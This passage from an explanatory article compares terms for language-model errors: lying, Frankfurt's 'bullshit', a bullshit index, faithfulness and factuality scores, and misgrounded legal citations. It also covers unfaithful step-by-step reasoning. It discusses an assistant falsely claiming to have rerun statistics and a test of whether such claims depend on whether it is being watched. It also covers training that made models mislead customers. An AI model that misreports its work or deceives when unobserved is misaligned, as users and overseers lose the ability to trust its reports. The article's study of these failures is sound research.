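| Contrary to the model's belief | The assistant also says consistently, when asked neutrally in different ways, that it did not rerun the statistics |
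| A lie | There is also evidence that the assistant made the claim because of what it would lead the user to believe |

For the last kind, the Office of Research Integrity's misconduct guidance recommends emails from the time, successive versions of files and interviews. It also lists suspicious patterns, such as falsifications that all support the same hypothesis. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of an email is the reasoning it writes before an answer. If the model noted there that the rerun was missing and planned to report one anyway, that would be strong evidence of a lie. The absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the model did not lie, because a model does not necessarily write down everything that affects its answer.

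Patterns in errors are easier to collect. If a model's false reports of reruns nearly always confirm the original result, the errors are probably not random. But training could produce this bias by rewarding reports that please users, even if nothing in the model represents the reports as false. The pattern would therefore show that the errors serve a purpose, but not that the model made them intentionally.

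A tester could look for evidence of intent by giving an assistant the same task many times, telling it in half of the runs that the user will see the log and in the other half that the log is hidden. If the assistant claimed reruns that never happened mainly when it was told the log was hidden, the claims would seem to depend on whether the user could find out. If it made them equally often either way, a habit learned from training, or indifference to whether the claim is true, would explain the result at least as well as an intent to deceive.

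Developers can fix the error without waiting for this evidence. A program can compare every report of completed work with the log and flag mismatches, whatever their cause. The cause matters more for training. An assistant that overlooks its log may need clearer records, while one that makes false claims when it expects no check might respond to a visible check by behaving well only when watched.

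## Bullshit: indifference to truth as the explanation

A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that people also mislead each other by talking without caring whether what they say is true. He called this "bullshit" in a 1986 essay, *On Bullshit*, which became a short book in 2005. The term describes how someone comes to make a statement, so a true statement can be bullshit too. Several philosophers now apply the term to language models.

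### What liars and bullshitters hide

Suppose a used-car dealer knows that a car has worn brakes and tells a customer that they are new. The dealer is lying. Another dealer has never looked at the brakes and says the same thing because it helps to sell cars. That dealer is bullshitting, even if the brakes turn out to be new.

The philosophy paper *Epistemically exploitative bullshit* explains that Frankfurt's liar mainly wants to deceive the listener about a fact, and hides the lying only so that the lie will work. Bullshitters might not deceive us about the facts or their own beliefs, Frankfurt writes in a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, but they necessarily try to deceive us about their "enterprise", or what they are doing. For example, a car dealer's customer thinks the dealer is describing the car, while the dealer is only trying to sell it.

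Frankfurt's bullshitters have a purpose. They care mainly about whether their words succeed in manipulating people's opinions and attitudes, as *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* summarizes his account. Frankfurt thought bullshit was a greater threat to truth than lying, because a liar at least takes account of the facts.

### The argument about ChatGPT

In 2024 three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, argued that ChatGPT's output is bullshit. Their argument has roughly three steps:

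1. Developers design language models to produce text that resembles human writing, by choosing likely continuations.
2. A system that works this way produces statements without any concern for whether they are true.
3. A statement that someone or something produces without concern for its truth is bullshit, whether or not it happens to be true.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that likely text is often true, since people write true sentences more often than chance would predict. But human bullshitters are often right too, and saying some true things makes them more convincing.

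They defend the second step by considering two possibilities. If ChatGPT has no intentions, it can't intend to tell the truth. If it does have intentions, its design suggests that it intends to produce convincing text. They answer the objection that a rock doesn't care about truth either, yet isn't a bullshitter, by saying that ChatGPT produces meaningful sentences that look like statements of fact.

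They also distinguish two forms of bullshit. Soft bullshit requires only indifference to truth, while hard bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, as in Frankfurt's explicit definition. They are confident that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit, but say that whether it produces hard bullshit depends on disputed views about minds.

Their case for the hard form starts from training, which favours systems that seem like ordinary conversation partners. This gives ChatGPT the function of seeming like one, much as natural selection gives the heart the function of pumping blood. If such a function can count as an intention, ChatGPT intends to pass for a speaker with beliefs and aims. Even if it has no intentions, a person using it may supply them, as when a student hands in a generated essay to appear to understand the subject.

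Like Østergaard and Nielbo, Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to "hallucination" because models don't perceive anything. They add that nothing unusual happens when a model produces a false statement. They also reject "confabulation", because describing a false answer as filling a gap makes it sound like an exception. In their view, both words wrongly imply that the model is trying to convey information.

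They also think a bad metaphor can lead people to try the wrong fix. If models hallucinated their sources, access to real sources should fix the problem. Yet in tests from 2023, ChatGPT still made mistakes when it could use a search engine or the mathematical program Wolfram Alpha. This is weak support for their view, because a fix can be useful without removing every error, and Wolfram Alpha moderately improved ChatGPT's answers to simple questions.

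They later made their case to the general public in *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a Scientific American article that calls talk of hallucination misleading and potentially damaging.

### A name for every answer

By this argument, all six sample errors are bullshit. The correct licence date in error 2 is also bullshit, and a summary that correctly said 24 patients improved would be too. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept this, and want people to be wary of ChatGPT even when it is right. But a user who is already wary needs to know which statements to check, and calling them all bullshit doesn't identify those.

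It also leaves much of each error unexplained. Gravity acts on every aircraft, so investigators have to look for something else to explain a crash. Similarly, if a model is indifferent to truth in everything it writes, that indifference can't explain why it copied the total of 40 patients correctly but changed 24 to 34, or why an assistant names the drug's target correctly under one wording and wrongly under another.

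David Gunkel and Simon Coghlan (2025) propose applying the word "bullshit" to the output instead of the process. Some answers would then be bullshit because they are false, exaggerated, illogical or shallow, and others would not. Wyatt's talk *Output first* builds on their proposal and gives two examples. In the first, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on a theory of truth, none of which exists. In the second, Claude reviews a draft philosophy paper and finds real flaws that the author had missed. Most people would call only the list bullshit, but Hicks, Humphries and Slater have to apply the word to both.

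Wyatt defines an assertion as bullshit if someone or something offers it as a contribution to an inquiry but it doesn't further any of the inquiry's aims. The list of nonexistent articles and error 3 both fit this definition. Whether the licence date in error 2 fits depends on what the user wanted to know. It might help a user deciding whether to prescribe the drug, but not one who only wants to check what the report contains.

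This version is more selective, but it loses most of what made Frankfurt's idea distinctive. A careful scientist with a faulty instrument may report a measurement that contributes nothing to an inquiry. On Wyatt's definition, the report could be bullshit even though the scientist cared about the truth. The word then means something close to "worthless", regardless of the cause.

### Whether indifference needs a mind

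Other critics object that a program can't be indifferent. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* argues that Hicks, Humphries and Slater misapply Frankfurt's concept to something that is not an agent. Gunkel and Coghlan point out that a human bullshitter could care about the truth, while it is highly contentious whether a model could. If these critics are right, "bullshit" humanizes the model, which is one of the complaints that Hicks, Humphries and Slater make about "hallucination" and "confabulation".

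They can answer that soft bullshit requires only a lack of concern for truth, and that something without a mind has no such concern. Routledge (2025) replies in *ChatGPT is not bullshit* that lack of concern isn't enough, because an actor rehearsing a script is indifferent to whether the lines are true but isn't bullshitting. Routledge thinks bullshit also requires an ulterior motive, and that chatbots have none.

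In a reply, Fisher (2024) avoids both problems by defining "mindless bullshitting" as responding to a request for facts without having assessed whether the response is true. The definition doesn't require the model to have attitudes, or even to count as a speaker. It also excludes actors and fiction writers, because their audiences haven't asked for facts.

Under Fisher's definition, developers can reduce bullshitting. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT about the time the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond. It described a garden party in the summer of 1992, a misstep and a crowd of photographers. A month later, it replied to the same question that no such incident was known. Fisher suggests that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. Two conversations can't establish this, since a change in training or chance in sampling could also explain the difference.

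An assistant that looks up its answer is not bullshitting by Fisher's definition, even if it relies on a poor source. So the Google search summary that repeated an April Fools' story about bees probably would not count as bullshit. Error 4 would count if the assistant wrote the misconception without any check, but not if it found it on a web page. Error 6 would count if the assistant reported the rerun without consulting the log. Fisher's definition is more useful to a developer than the original because it points to a missing step in the system. Its weakness is that even a very poor check would keep an answer from counting as bullshit.

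### Whether models track the truth

Routledge also disputes the claim that models are indifferent to truth. A model with good training data can track truth indirectly, much as a compass responds only to the Earth's magnetic field yet helps people find geographic north. For example, the most likely word after "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" is also the word that makes the sentence true.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater had already allowed for this kind of accuracy, which they consider incidental. They disagree with Routledge partly because they judge indifference by what the model is for, while he judges it by whether the output depends on the facts. The compass is a good counterexample to the idea that a reliable guide to the truth must aim at it. But compasses are less reliable near the magnetic poles, and a language model's indirect guide to the truth also fails in some cases. In error 4, the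 most likely text is false because the misconception is so common.

Gunkel and Coghlan raise the stronger objection that developers also train models to be correct. The first step of the original argument then only partly describes the purpose of the training. How much this matters depends on what the developers reward. If a program checks each answer against a known solution, a plausible but false answer gets no reward. Human ratings encourage truth only as far as the raters can recognize it.

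Some researchers have found signals inside models that indicate whether a statement is true. These signals count against the claim that models have no information about truth, but they don't refute the charge of bullshit. A car dealer who says whatever will make the sale is bullshitting even if he knows the brakes are worn. The important question is whether the signals affect what the model writes.

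### The bullshit index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth. Unlike Fisher, they treat AI systems as agents that can bullshit in Frankfurt's full sense, with "effective" beliefs and intentions that researchers can infer from their behaviour.

Their bullshit index compares two numbers for each of many statements. The model's belief, *p*, is the probability it gives to the statement being true when the researchers ask a multiple-choice question. Its claim, *y*, is 1 if it tells the user that the statement is true and 0 if it says that it is false. The index is

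BI = 1 − |*r*|, where *r* = (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / *σ* × √(*q*(1 − *q*)).

Here *μ*₁ is the average belief in the statements the model claims are true, *μ*₀ is the average for those it claims are false, *σ* is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and *q* is the share of statements it claims are true. The quantity *r* is the ordinary correlation between beliefs and claims. An index near 0 means that the claims closely follow beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they hardly depend on them.

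For example, suppose a customer asks a sales assistant whether each of four products has a certain feature. The assistant's beliefs that they do are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. Some possible sets of claims give these results:

| Claims about the four products | *r* | Bullshit index |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| No, no, yes, yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Yes, yes, yes, no | 0.65 | 0.35 |
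| Yes, no, no, yes | 0 | 1 |
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | Undefined | Undefined |

In the third row, *μ*₁ is 0.63, *μ*₀ is 0.10, *σ* is 0.354 and *q* is 0.75, which gives the correlation of 0.65. The first two rows have the same index because a consistent liar's claims depend on the truth as much as an honest speaker's do. Liang and colleagues use the sign of *r* to tell the two apart.

### What training on ratings changed

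Liang and colleagues tested two small models, Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, before and after training on human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The models acted as sales assistants in an online shop. Customers could see only the prices of three products and asked about a feature they wanted. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. The assistant was told that the cheapest product had the feature, that it didn't, or nothing about whether it did.

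The table gives the share of answers in which Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature:

| Assistant's information | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The information is missing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The bullshit index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, rather than much more confused about it.

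One customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before the training, Llama-2-7b answered that the information didn't specify the screen type for two sets and that the third was not OLED. Afterwards, it said the first two "could potentially deliver" better pictures with deeper blacks. The customer would probably take this as a reason to buy one, although the assistant had no information showing that either had an OLED screen.

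More than 80% of the responses after training received the highest satisfaction rating. This is good evidence that training on human ratings can reduce a model's concern for truth instead of creating it. It doesn't show that all training on human feedback has this effect, since the researchers deliberately studied a reward for immediate satisfaction. The models are also small and old by current standards.

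Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. All four became more common after the training. The increases ranged from 26.8% to 57.8% in the shop, but only from about 8% to 10% on a more varied set of 2,400 scenarios. In the shop, paltering became the kind that worsened customers' decisions the most. None of the six sample errors is a clear case of paltering, and most definitions of hallucination would exclude it because its statements are true.

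These kinds of language are hard to identify. Liang and colleagues used an OpenAI model to label answers and compared its labels with people's in two studies, with 1,200 and 300 participants. Agreement among the people was close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched the majority label in 70% to 90% of cases, and in all cases where at least 80% of the people agreed. "Bullshit" may therefore be better for describing a pattern across many answers than for labeling a single answer.

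### Whether the index measures Frankfurt's notion

The index captures the difference between lying and indifference fairly well. A dealer who says "yes" to every question is not using the truth to choose an answer, even to say the opposite. Ren and colleagues' test of lying would count each false "yes" that contradicts the model's belief as a lie. Liang and colleagues look at the whole pattern, including how often the model says "yes" when that is the true answer.

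Yet the index fails in the simplest case of indifference. If an assistant always says "yes", the correlation is undefined, as in the last row of the worked example. The formula also has no value of *y* for "I don't know", which is often the best answer when the information is missing.

A high index can have other explanations. Liang and colleagues found scores of 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, but they used only scenarios in which the assistant's information included something negative about the product or service. A model's beliefs may vary little across such scenarios, which can make the correlation weak even if the model usually tells the truth. The published table also seems to contain a misprint. It gives a correlation of −0.48 for GPT-4o-mini, which would make the index 0.52. The printed index of 0.952 would fit a correlation of −0.048.

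Even with a better set of scenarios, the index would measure only the indifference in Frankfurt's account, not whether the model tries to hide its purpose. In the shop, training gives the model something like a purpose by rewarding answers that please customers, but this doesn't show whether the model conceals that purpose as a human salesperson would.

The index also conflicts with Hicks, Humphries and Slater's argument that everything a language model writes is bullshit. Liang and colleagues treat indifference to truth as a matter of degree, say that training can increase it, and distinguish bullshit from honest mistakes that follow a model's inaccurate beliefs. Error 4 would normally be an honest mistake in this sense, because the assistant repeats the misconception however the user asks.

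*Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT* (Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues, 2024) approaches the question with statistical analysis of text. This may identify a style that chatbots share with human bullshitters, but style alone can't show whether a writer cared about the truth, because careful writers can be pompous and bullshit can be written plainly.

### Botshit, stochastic parroting and narrower words

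"Botshit" usually refers to unreliable chatbot output that people use uncritically. Error 3 becomes botshit when the user copies the nonexistent study into an article without looking for it. The word is useful because it directs attention to the person, who could have checked. But its meaning has already started to change. Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics* reports that some academics use it for bland AI-written passages in student work, even though such passages may contain no errors.

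Maleki and colleagues suggest that fabricated facts are caused by "stochastic parroting", a term from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. "Stochastic" means random, but error 4, which repetition explains well, doesn't vary. Error 3 does vary, and the assistant may be recombining familiar names and titles, but it can't be repeating a reference to a study that never existed. Like "bullshit", the term describes how a model is said to produce all its text, so it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

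It is also unclear whether such a strong word changes behaviour for the better. Tigard (2025), in *On bullshit, large language models, and the need to curb your enthusiasm*, asks when it is a good idea to call bullshit on an AI program, and argues that doing so requires understanding both bullshit and how these models work. According to Routledge, the Glasgow philosophers hoped their description would discourage students from using ChatGPT. Routledge cites a 2025 survey in which 88% of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53% the year before. The survey can't isolate the word's effect, but it suggests that any deterrent effect was small compared with the growth in use.

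Routledge (2025) argues in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* that the rhetoric of bullshit undermines efforts to teach students to use AI critically. Routledge suggests narrower words, such as "botsplaining" for confident but baseless explanations and "botlicking" for flattering ones. With these words, a student at least knows what to look for in a particular answer. But a false claim about a drug's target would still count as "botsplaining" whether the assistant lacked the information or failed to retrieve it.

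## Unfaithful, ungrounded and non-factual: words for what the output conflicts with

"Unfaithful", "ungrounded" and "non-factual" describe an output that doesn't match a reference, such as a document or the facts of the world. They don't explain why the mismatch occurred. In error 1, the summary is unfaithful to the trial report because it gives 34 improved patients instead of 24. The word fits whether the model miscopied the figure or had learned in training to exaggerate good news. It also doesn't imply that the model perceives, remembers or wants anything, any more than calling a translation unfaithful does.

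### Contradictions and additions

Researchers who study summaries usually call an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something readers can't confirm from the source. By this rule, error 1 is intrinsic and error 2 (the correct licence date) is extrinsic.

Maynez and colleagues drew the line differently in their 2020 study of BBC articles, by where the content came from. An intrinsic hallucination misused material from the article, and an extrinsic one added material from outside it. One system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which was intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the office of mayor. Another called the politician Zac Goldsmith "Nigel", which was extrinsic because that name is not in the article.

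But "Nigel" also contradicts the article, so it would be intrinsic under the usual rule. The two rules also classify Error 1 differently, because 34 contradicts the report but doesn't appear in it. If the summary had said that all 40 patients improved, the error would be intrinsic under both rules. Anyone comparing rates of intrinsic errors across studies therefore needs to check which rule each study used.

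Adding background was normal for this kind of summary, but the systems misused the article's content more often than journalists did. All three annotators found the same extrinsic material in 73.1% of the journalists' summaries and in 63.3% to 71.5% of each system's. The figures for intrinsic errors were 7.4% for the journalists and 16.9% to 19.9% for the systems.

Studies disagree about how many additions are true, partly because they count different things. Cao and colleagues examined 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar details in 800 machine-written summaries. Of the 862 details that came from outside the article, 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm. Maynez and colleagues judged each summary as a whole, so one false detail could outweigh a true one. For example, the summary that correctly added "2016" also named a nonexistent politician, Zac Goldwin, so they judged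 it non-factual.

Cao and colleagues also found that detecting an addition is easier than deciding whether it is true. Their method hides a detail and compares how probable it is with and without the article. It identified additions with 93.1% accuracy, and word matching, which looks for the detail's words in the article, was almost as accurate at 92.9%. For deciding whether a detail was factual, their method was 91.0% accurate and word matching was 81.3% accurate.

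### Two scores for one summary

Many researchers now call agreement with the source faithfulness and agreement with the world factuality. Suppose that a summary of the drug trial makes five claims:

| Claim | Does the report support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| The trial had 40 patients | Yes | Yes |
| 34 patients improved | No, the report says 24 | No |
| Treatment lasted 12 weeks | Yes | Yes |
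| Headache was the most common side effect | Yes | Yes |
| The drug received its licence in March 2019 | No, the report doesn't mention it | Yes |

The report supports three of the five claims, so faithfulness is 3/5. Four are true, so factuality is 4/5. Correcting 34 to 24 would raise both scores. Deleting the licence date would raise faithfulness to 3/4 but lower factuality to 3/4, because the summary would lose a true claim.

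A claim can also be faithful and false. If the treatment lasted 10 weeks and the report misprints this as 12, a summary that gives the length as 12 weeks is faithful to the report but false.

*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) scores descriptions of places in this way. The model receives a brief with local data, and the researchers judge each claim's source and correctness separately. They call a restaurant count that differs from the brief "brief-false", a correct neighbourhood name that is not in the brief "recall", and an unsupported number of transit stations "hallucination". Under these labels, error 1 is brief-false and error 2 is recall, so neither is a hallucination.

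Other researchers treat both kinds of mismatch as hallucination. An influential 2023 survey by Huang and colleagues divided hallucinations into "factuality hallucinations" and "faithfulness hallucinations". In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object that this mixes up two separate problems, hallucination and factuality. They use "hallucination" only for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input.

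Bang and colleagues illustrate the difference with questions about the Summer Olympics. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 says that the latest Games took place in Tokyo. After the 2024 Games in Paris this is false, but it agrees with the training data, so they don't call it a hallucination. In their other example, a document says that the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" would be true but still a hallucination, because it conflicts with the document.

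Bang and colleagues argue that the two problems need different remedies. Declining to answer when it lacks information makes a model hallucinate less but doesn't give it any new information, while providing additional documents can improve its factuality. Outsiders usually can't inspect a leading model's training data, so Bang and colleagues assume that the data includes Wikipedia and ask about things that don't exist, such as an invented bookshop in Hong Kong. The bookshop test resembles error 3, the nonexistent study.

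Their definitions also change "extrinsic" to mean that a hallucination conflicts with the training data, so error 2 is no longer extrinsic if the model learned the correct date in training. It would be intrinsic, because their definition of "intrinsic" includes content that the input doesn't support. The licence date could therefore be called an extrinsic hallucination in one paper and an intrinsic one in another.

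### How a program reaches the score of 3/5

An automatic checker can calculate faithfulness in three steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into claims that each state one thing.
2. A second model reads the report with one claim at a time and estimates the probability that the report implies the claim.
3. The program counts a claim as supported if its probability is above 0.5, and divides the number of supported claims by the total.

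For the five claims above, the probabilities might be 0.97, 0.04, 0.93, 0.91 and 0.22. Three are above 0.5, so the score is 3/5. The same procedure can measure factuality if the reference is an encyclopedia instead of the report. *CHI* (2026) traces the approach to FActScore, a 2023 method that splits biographies into small facts and checks them against Wikipedia.

Some checkers skip the first step and test whole sentences. *Faithful by Design* (2026) did this for 1,800 summaries of clinical trials, written by three models for three kinds of reader. This method is faster, but the score depends on how the writer arranges the claims. The five claims could fit into two sentences: "Of 40 patients treated for 12 weeks, 34 improved. The drug, licensed in March 2019, most often caused headaches." Each sentence contains one unsupported claim, so a strict checker would give the summary 0/2.

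*Averaging Bias* (2026) split the sentences in two collections of summaries into claims and found an average of 4.7 claims per sentence in one collection and 5.0 in the other. If each claim in a five-claim sentence independently had a 95% chance of being supported, the whole sentence would have only a 77% chance of being fully supported.

Splitting the text into claims causes few errors. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misstated the original answer, but 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. For example, no checker can test "It received its licence in March 2019" without knowing what "it" is. *DecMetrics* (2025) uses a model to add the missing context to each claim. It also identifies claims that nobody could verify, such as hypothetical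 examples, because counting these as errors would be unfair.

More serious mistakes can happen when a claim still has several parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that its system tended to accept such claims on partial evidence. A checker might pass "34 of 40 patients improved in 12 weeks" when the report confirms only the 40 patients and the 12 weeks.

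Even a correct average doesn't show what kind of error occurred. *CHI* points out that a summary with three wrong names gets the same score as one with three wrong numbers. In the drug example, the false patient count and the true licence date each take one fifth off the score, though only the first would mislead a doctor about how well the drug works.

A summary can also get a high faithfulness score by saying very little. Maynez and colleagues note that a summary consisting of the article's first sentence is always faithful. They recommend combining a faithfulness score with a measure of how much important content the summary includes.

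### Results from Vectara's leaderboard

The AI company Vectara maintains a public test of faithful summarization. It announced a harder version shortly after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the results in that announcement are about a year old. Models summarize more than 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. Vectara's own detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

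Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, did best, with hallucinations in 3.3% of its summaries. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had them in 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

Under the prompt, models must use only the passage, without inferring anything or using their own knowledge, so adding a correct licence date would count against them. These figures therefore don't mean that the smaller model knew more. More capable models may add more background or draw more conclusions, but the overall rates can't show whether this explains the difference.

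Vectara's rate also measures the share of summaries with a problem rather than the share of claims. If a summary makes 20 claims and each independently has a 0.5% chance of being unsupported, almost 10% of summaries will contain at least one unsupported claim. Vectara reports the average length of each model's summaries, which helps readers account for this. It also reports how often each model declines to summarize, since a model could otherwise lower its rate by refusing difficult articles.

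The results depend on the detector, which Vectara sells. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) examines the limitations of this detector and others, and proposes giving a language model examples of errors that people have marked in other summaries of the same article. This brought its judgments notably closer to human ones.

### Logical gaps and possible repairs

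In 2024 Kees van Deemter, a computer scientist at Utrecht University, argued that the usual definitions of hallucination have logical gaps. He studied how researchers classify hallucinations and omissions when programs turn data into text, and proposed a classification based on logic. An approach of this kind compares the content of the source, *D*, with the content of the output, *S*:

| Logical relation | Meaning for the output |
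|---|---|
| *D* and *S* imply each other | It has the same content as the source |
| *D* implies *S*, but *S* does not imply *D* | It leaves something out and adds nothing |
| *S* implies *D*, but *D* does not imply *S* | It adds something and leaves nothing out |
| Neither implies the other, but both could be true | It leaves something out and adds something |
| *D* and *S* cannot both be true | It contradicts the source |

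A good summary belongs in the second row because it has to leave things out. The five-claim summary belongs in the last row because of the patient count, but that classification doesn't show that the summary also adds a licence date. Testing each claim separately solves this problem.

Checking whether the source implies the output doesn't work when the source contradicts itself, because in standard logic a contradiction implies every statement. If the trial report gives 24 improved patients in the text and 26 in a table, it also implies that 34 improved, and error 1 counts as faithful. A tester needs a rule for which figure takes precedence.

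The definitions also need to specify what background knowledge a reader may use. The report doesn't state that 60% of patients improved, but this follows from 24 out of 40 by arithmetic. Other inferences require expertise. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) discusses inferences that are likely but not certain, and a reader's comment on the post gives a medical example. A summary may describe a patient with type 1 diabetes as dependent on insulin, but would need further evidence to say this of a patient with type 2 diabetes.

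Reiter also describes statements that are true but misleading. A basketball report said that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and that Isaiah Thomas "added 15". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Reiter would count this as a hallucination because it leads readers to believe something false. A claim-by-claim checker would probably miss it, because splitting the text removes the context that makes the statement misleading.

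Some words are vague, so the definition can't settle every case. Reiter asks whether it is false to call a tourist attraction "close" if it is 10 kilometres away. He also objects to treating all errors as equal. In a summary of a medical consultation, wrongly saying that the patient was vomiting is more dangerous than wrongly saying that the patient's wife was. A system that makes more errors than another may therefore be safer if fewer of its errors are serious.

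*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) partly addresses the problem by asking anyone who reports a hallucination to first specify the reference that counts as true, the inputs the model could see, and the rule for resolving conflicts between sources. Error 2 in the trial summary counts as a hallucination if the reference is the report alone, but not if it also includes facts about the world.

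This removes much of the disagreement about particular cases, though it doesn't make "close" any more precise. The paper also defines hallucination as inaccurate "world modeling", which involves incorrect beliefs about the reference world and so brings back a claim about what happens inside the model. Researchers can adopt the three specifications without accepting that claim.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

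When a model cites a source for a claim, the claim can also be checked against that source. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) developed terms for how a claim relates to its cited source while testing AI legal research tools for *Hallucination-Free?*. These tools search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model, which writes the answer.

The researchers first judged whether each answer was correct. They then gave each correct answer one of three labels, which they illustrate with the right to same-sex marriage in the United States:

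| Label | Citation for the correct answer that the right exists |
|---|---|
| Grounded | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right |
| Misgrounded | *Miranda v. Arizona*, a real case about something else |
| Ungrounded | None |

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They call an ungrounded answer incomplete, because it leaves out information a lawyer needs but doesn't make a false statement about a source.

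They asked the tools 202 questions between March and May 2024. Lexis+ AI's answers were accurate, meaning both correct and grounded, for 65% of the questions and hallucinated for about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on about 42% and hallucinated on about 33%. The hallucination rates combine false answers with misgrounded ones, so they don't show how common bad citations were. The tools may have improved since.

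Companies had advertised much better results, partly by using a narrower meaning of "hallucination". LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues say this is true only in that the links lead to real documents. When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case by a different judge. Under the narrower meaning, a tool that cited the same famous case in every answer would never hallucinate, even when the case was irrelevant to the question.

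A misgrounded citation can be harder to catch than a nonexistent one. A lawyer can find out that a case doesn't exist with a quick search, but has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support the claim. The first reference that ChatGPT gave Emsley was misgrounded, because it was a real study that did not focus on the thalamus. Error 2 would also be misgrounded if the assistant cited the trial report for the licence date. The date would still be correct, but a reader wouldn't find it in the report.

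"Grounded" has a weaker meaning in computer science than in law. In computer science, an answer is grounded if it follows the documents the model received, even if those are the wrong documents. Suppose the search finds a case that a higher court has since overruled, and the model summarizes it accurately. A computer scientist could call the summary grounded, even though a lawyer who relied on it could lose in court. Magesh and colleagues use the stricter legal meaning because they want to judge the search and the writing together.

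### The other meaning of "unfaithful"

Researchers also use "unfaithful" for written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. Many models write out steps before they answer, and users may take these steps as an explanation. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern and gave other plausible-sounding reasons instead.

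Unfaithful reasoning is a different failure from an unfaithful summary. Reasoning can be unfaithful even if every statement in it is true and the final answer is correct. Comparing the text with a document won't reveal the problem, so testers have to change something in the prompt, as Turpin and colleagues did, and see whether the answer changes without the model mentioning the reason. Calling reasoning unfaithful is also a claim about what produced the answer, whereas calling a summary unfaithful implies nothing about the cause.

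Both meanings can easily apply in one experiment. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) is about models that depart from a document without saying so. In one of its conditions, the model must reason step by step about what the document claims and then write a one-sentence summary. Suppose a model given the drug trial report correctly notes 24 patients in its reasoning and then writes 34 in the summary. The summary is unfaithful to the report. Whether the reasoning is also unfaithful depends on what led the model to write 34. The phrases "unfaithful to the source" and "unfaithful reasoning" make clear which meaning is intended.

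### Different errors with the same label

These terms work best when there is a document to compare with. They separate errors 1 and 2 clearly, but not the errors in answers that go beyond the report:

| Sample error | Compared with the assistant's material | Compared with the world |
|---|---|---|
| 1. 34 patients instead of 24 | Contradicts the report | Non-factual |
| 2. Correct licence date missing from the report | Not in the report | Factual |
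| 3. A different nonexistent study on each run | No source to compare with | Non-factual |
| 4. The same misconception under every wording | No source to compare with | Non-factual |
| 5. Wrong drug target under one wording | No source to compare with | Non-factual |
| 6. Claim to have rerun the statistics | Contradicts the log | Non-factual |

Errors 3, 4 and 5 all count as non-factual. That label is enough for a user who only needs to know that an answer is wrong. A developer who wants to fix the error also needs to know whether it persists when the user repeats or rewords the question, and comparing a single answer with the facts doesn't show that.

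## Error, mirage and other words that avoid comparison with minds

Words such as "non-factual" describe an answer without comparing the model to a person. "Hallucination", "confabulation" and "bullshit" all make that comparison. The philosophers Markus Pantsar and Regina Fabry call these three words mental metaphors, and argue in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes* that none of them helps people understand why chatbots get facts wrong.

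### Three ways a metaphor can fail

The argument uses conceptual metaphor theory, which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson introduced in 1980. A metaphor explains one thing, the target domain, through something more familiar, the source domain. It needs a mapping that pairs parts of the source with parts of the target. When people say "I'm a little rusty today", the source is machines, the target is the mind, and rust corresponds to lack of practice.

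Pantsar and Fabry describe three ways in which a metaphor can fail:

1. The source and target are not similar enough. "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out the fact that some snakes can kill.
2. Nobody knows a workable mapping. "Mathematics is poetry" might be true in some sense, but they know of no good account of which parts correspond.
3. The source is unclear. "Life is hell" suggests something very bad, but descriptions of hell differ greatly, and most people know more about life than about hell.

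They then apply these tests to the three mental metaphors:

| Metaphor | Too little similarity | No workable mapping | Unclear source |
|---|---|---|---|
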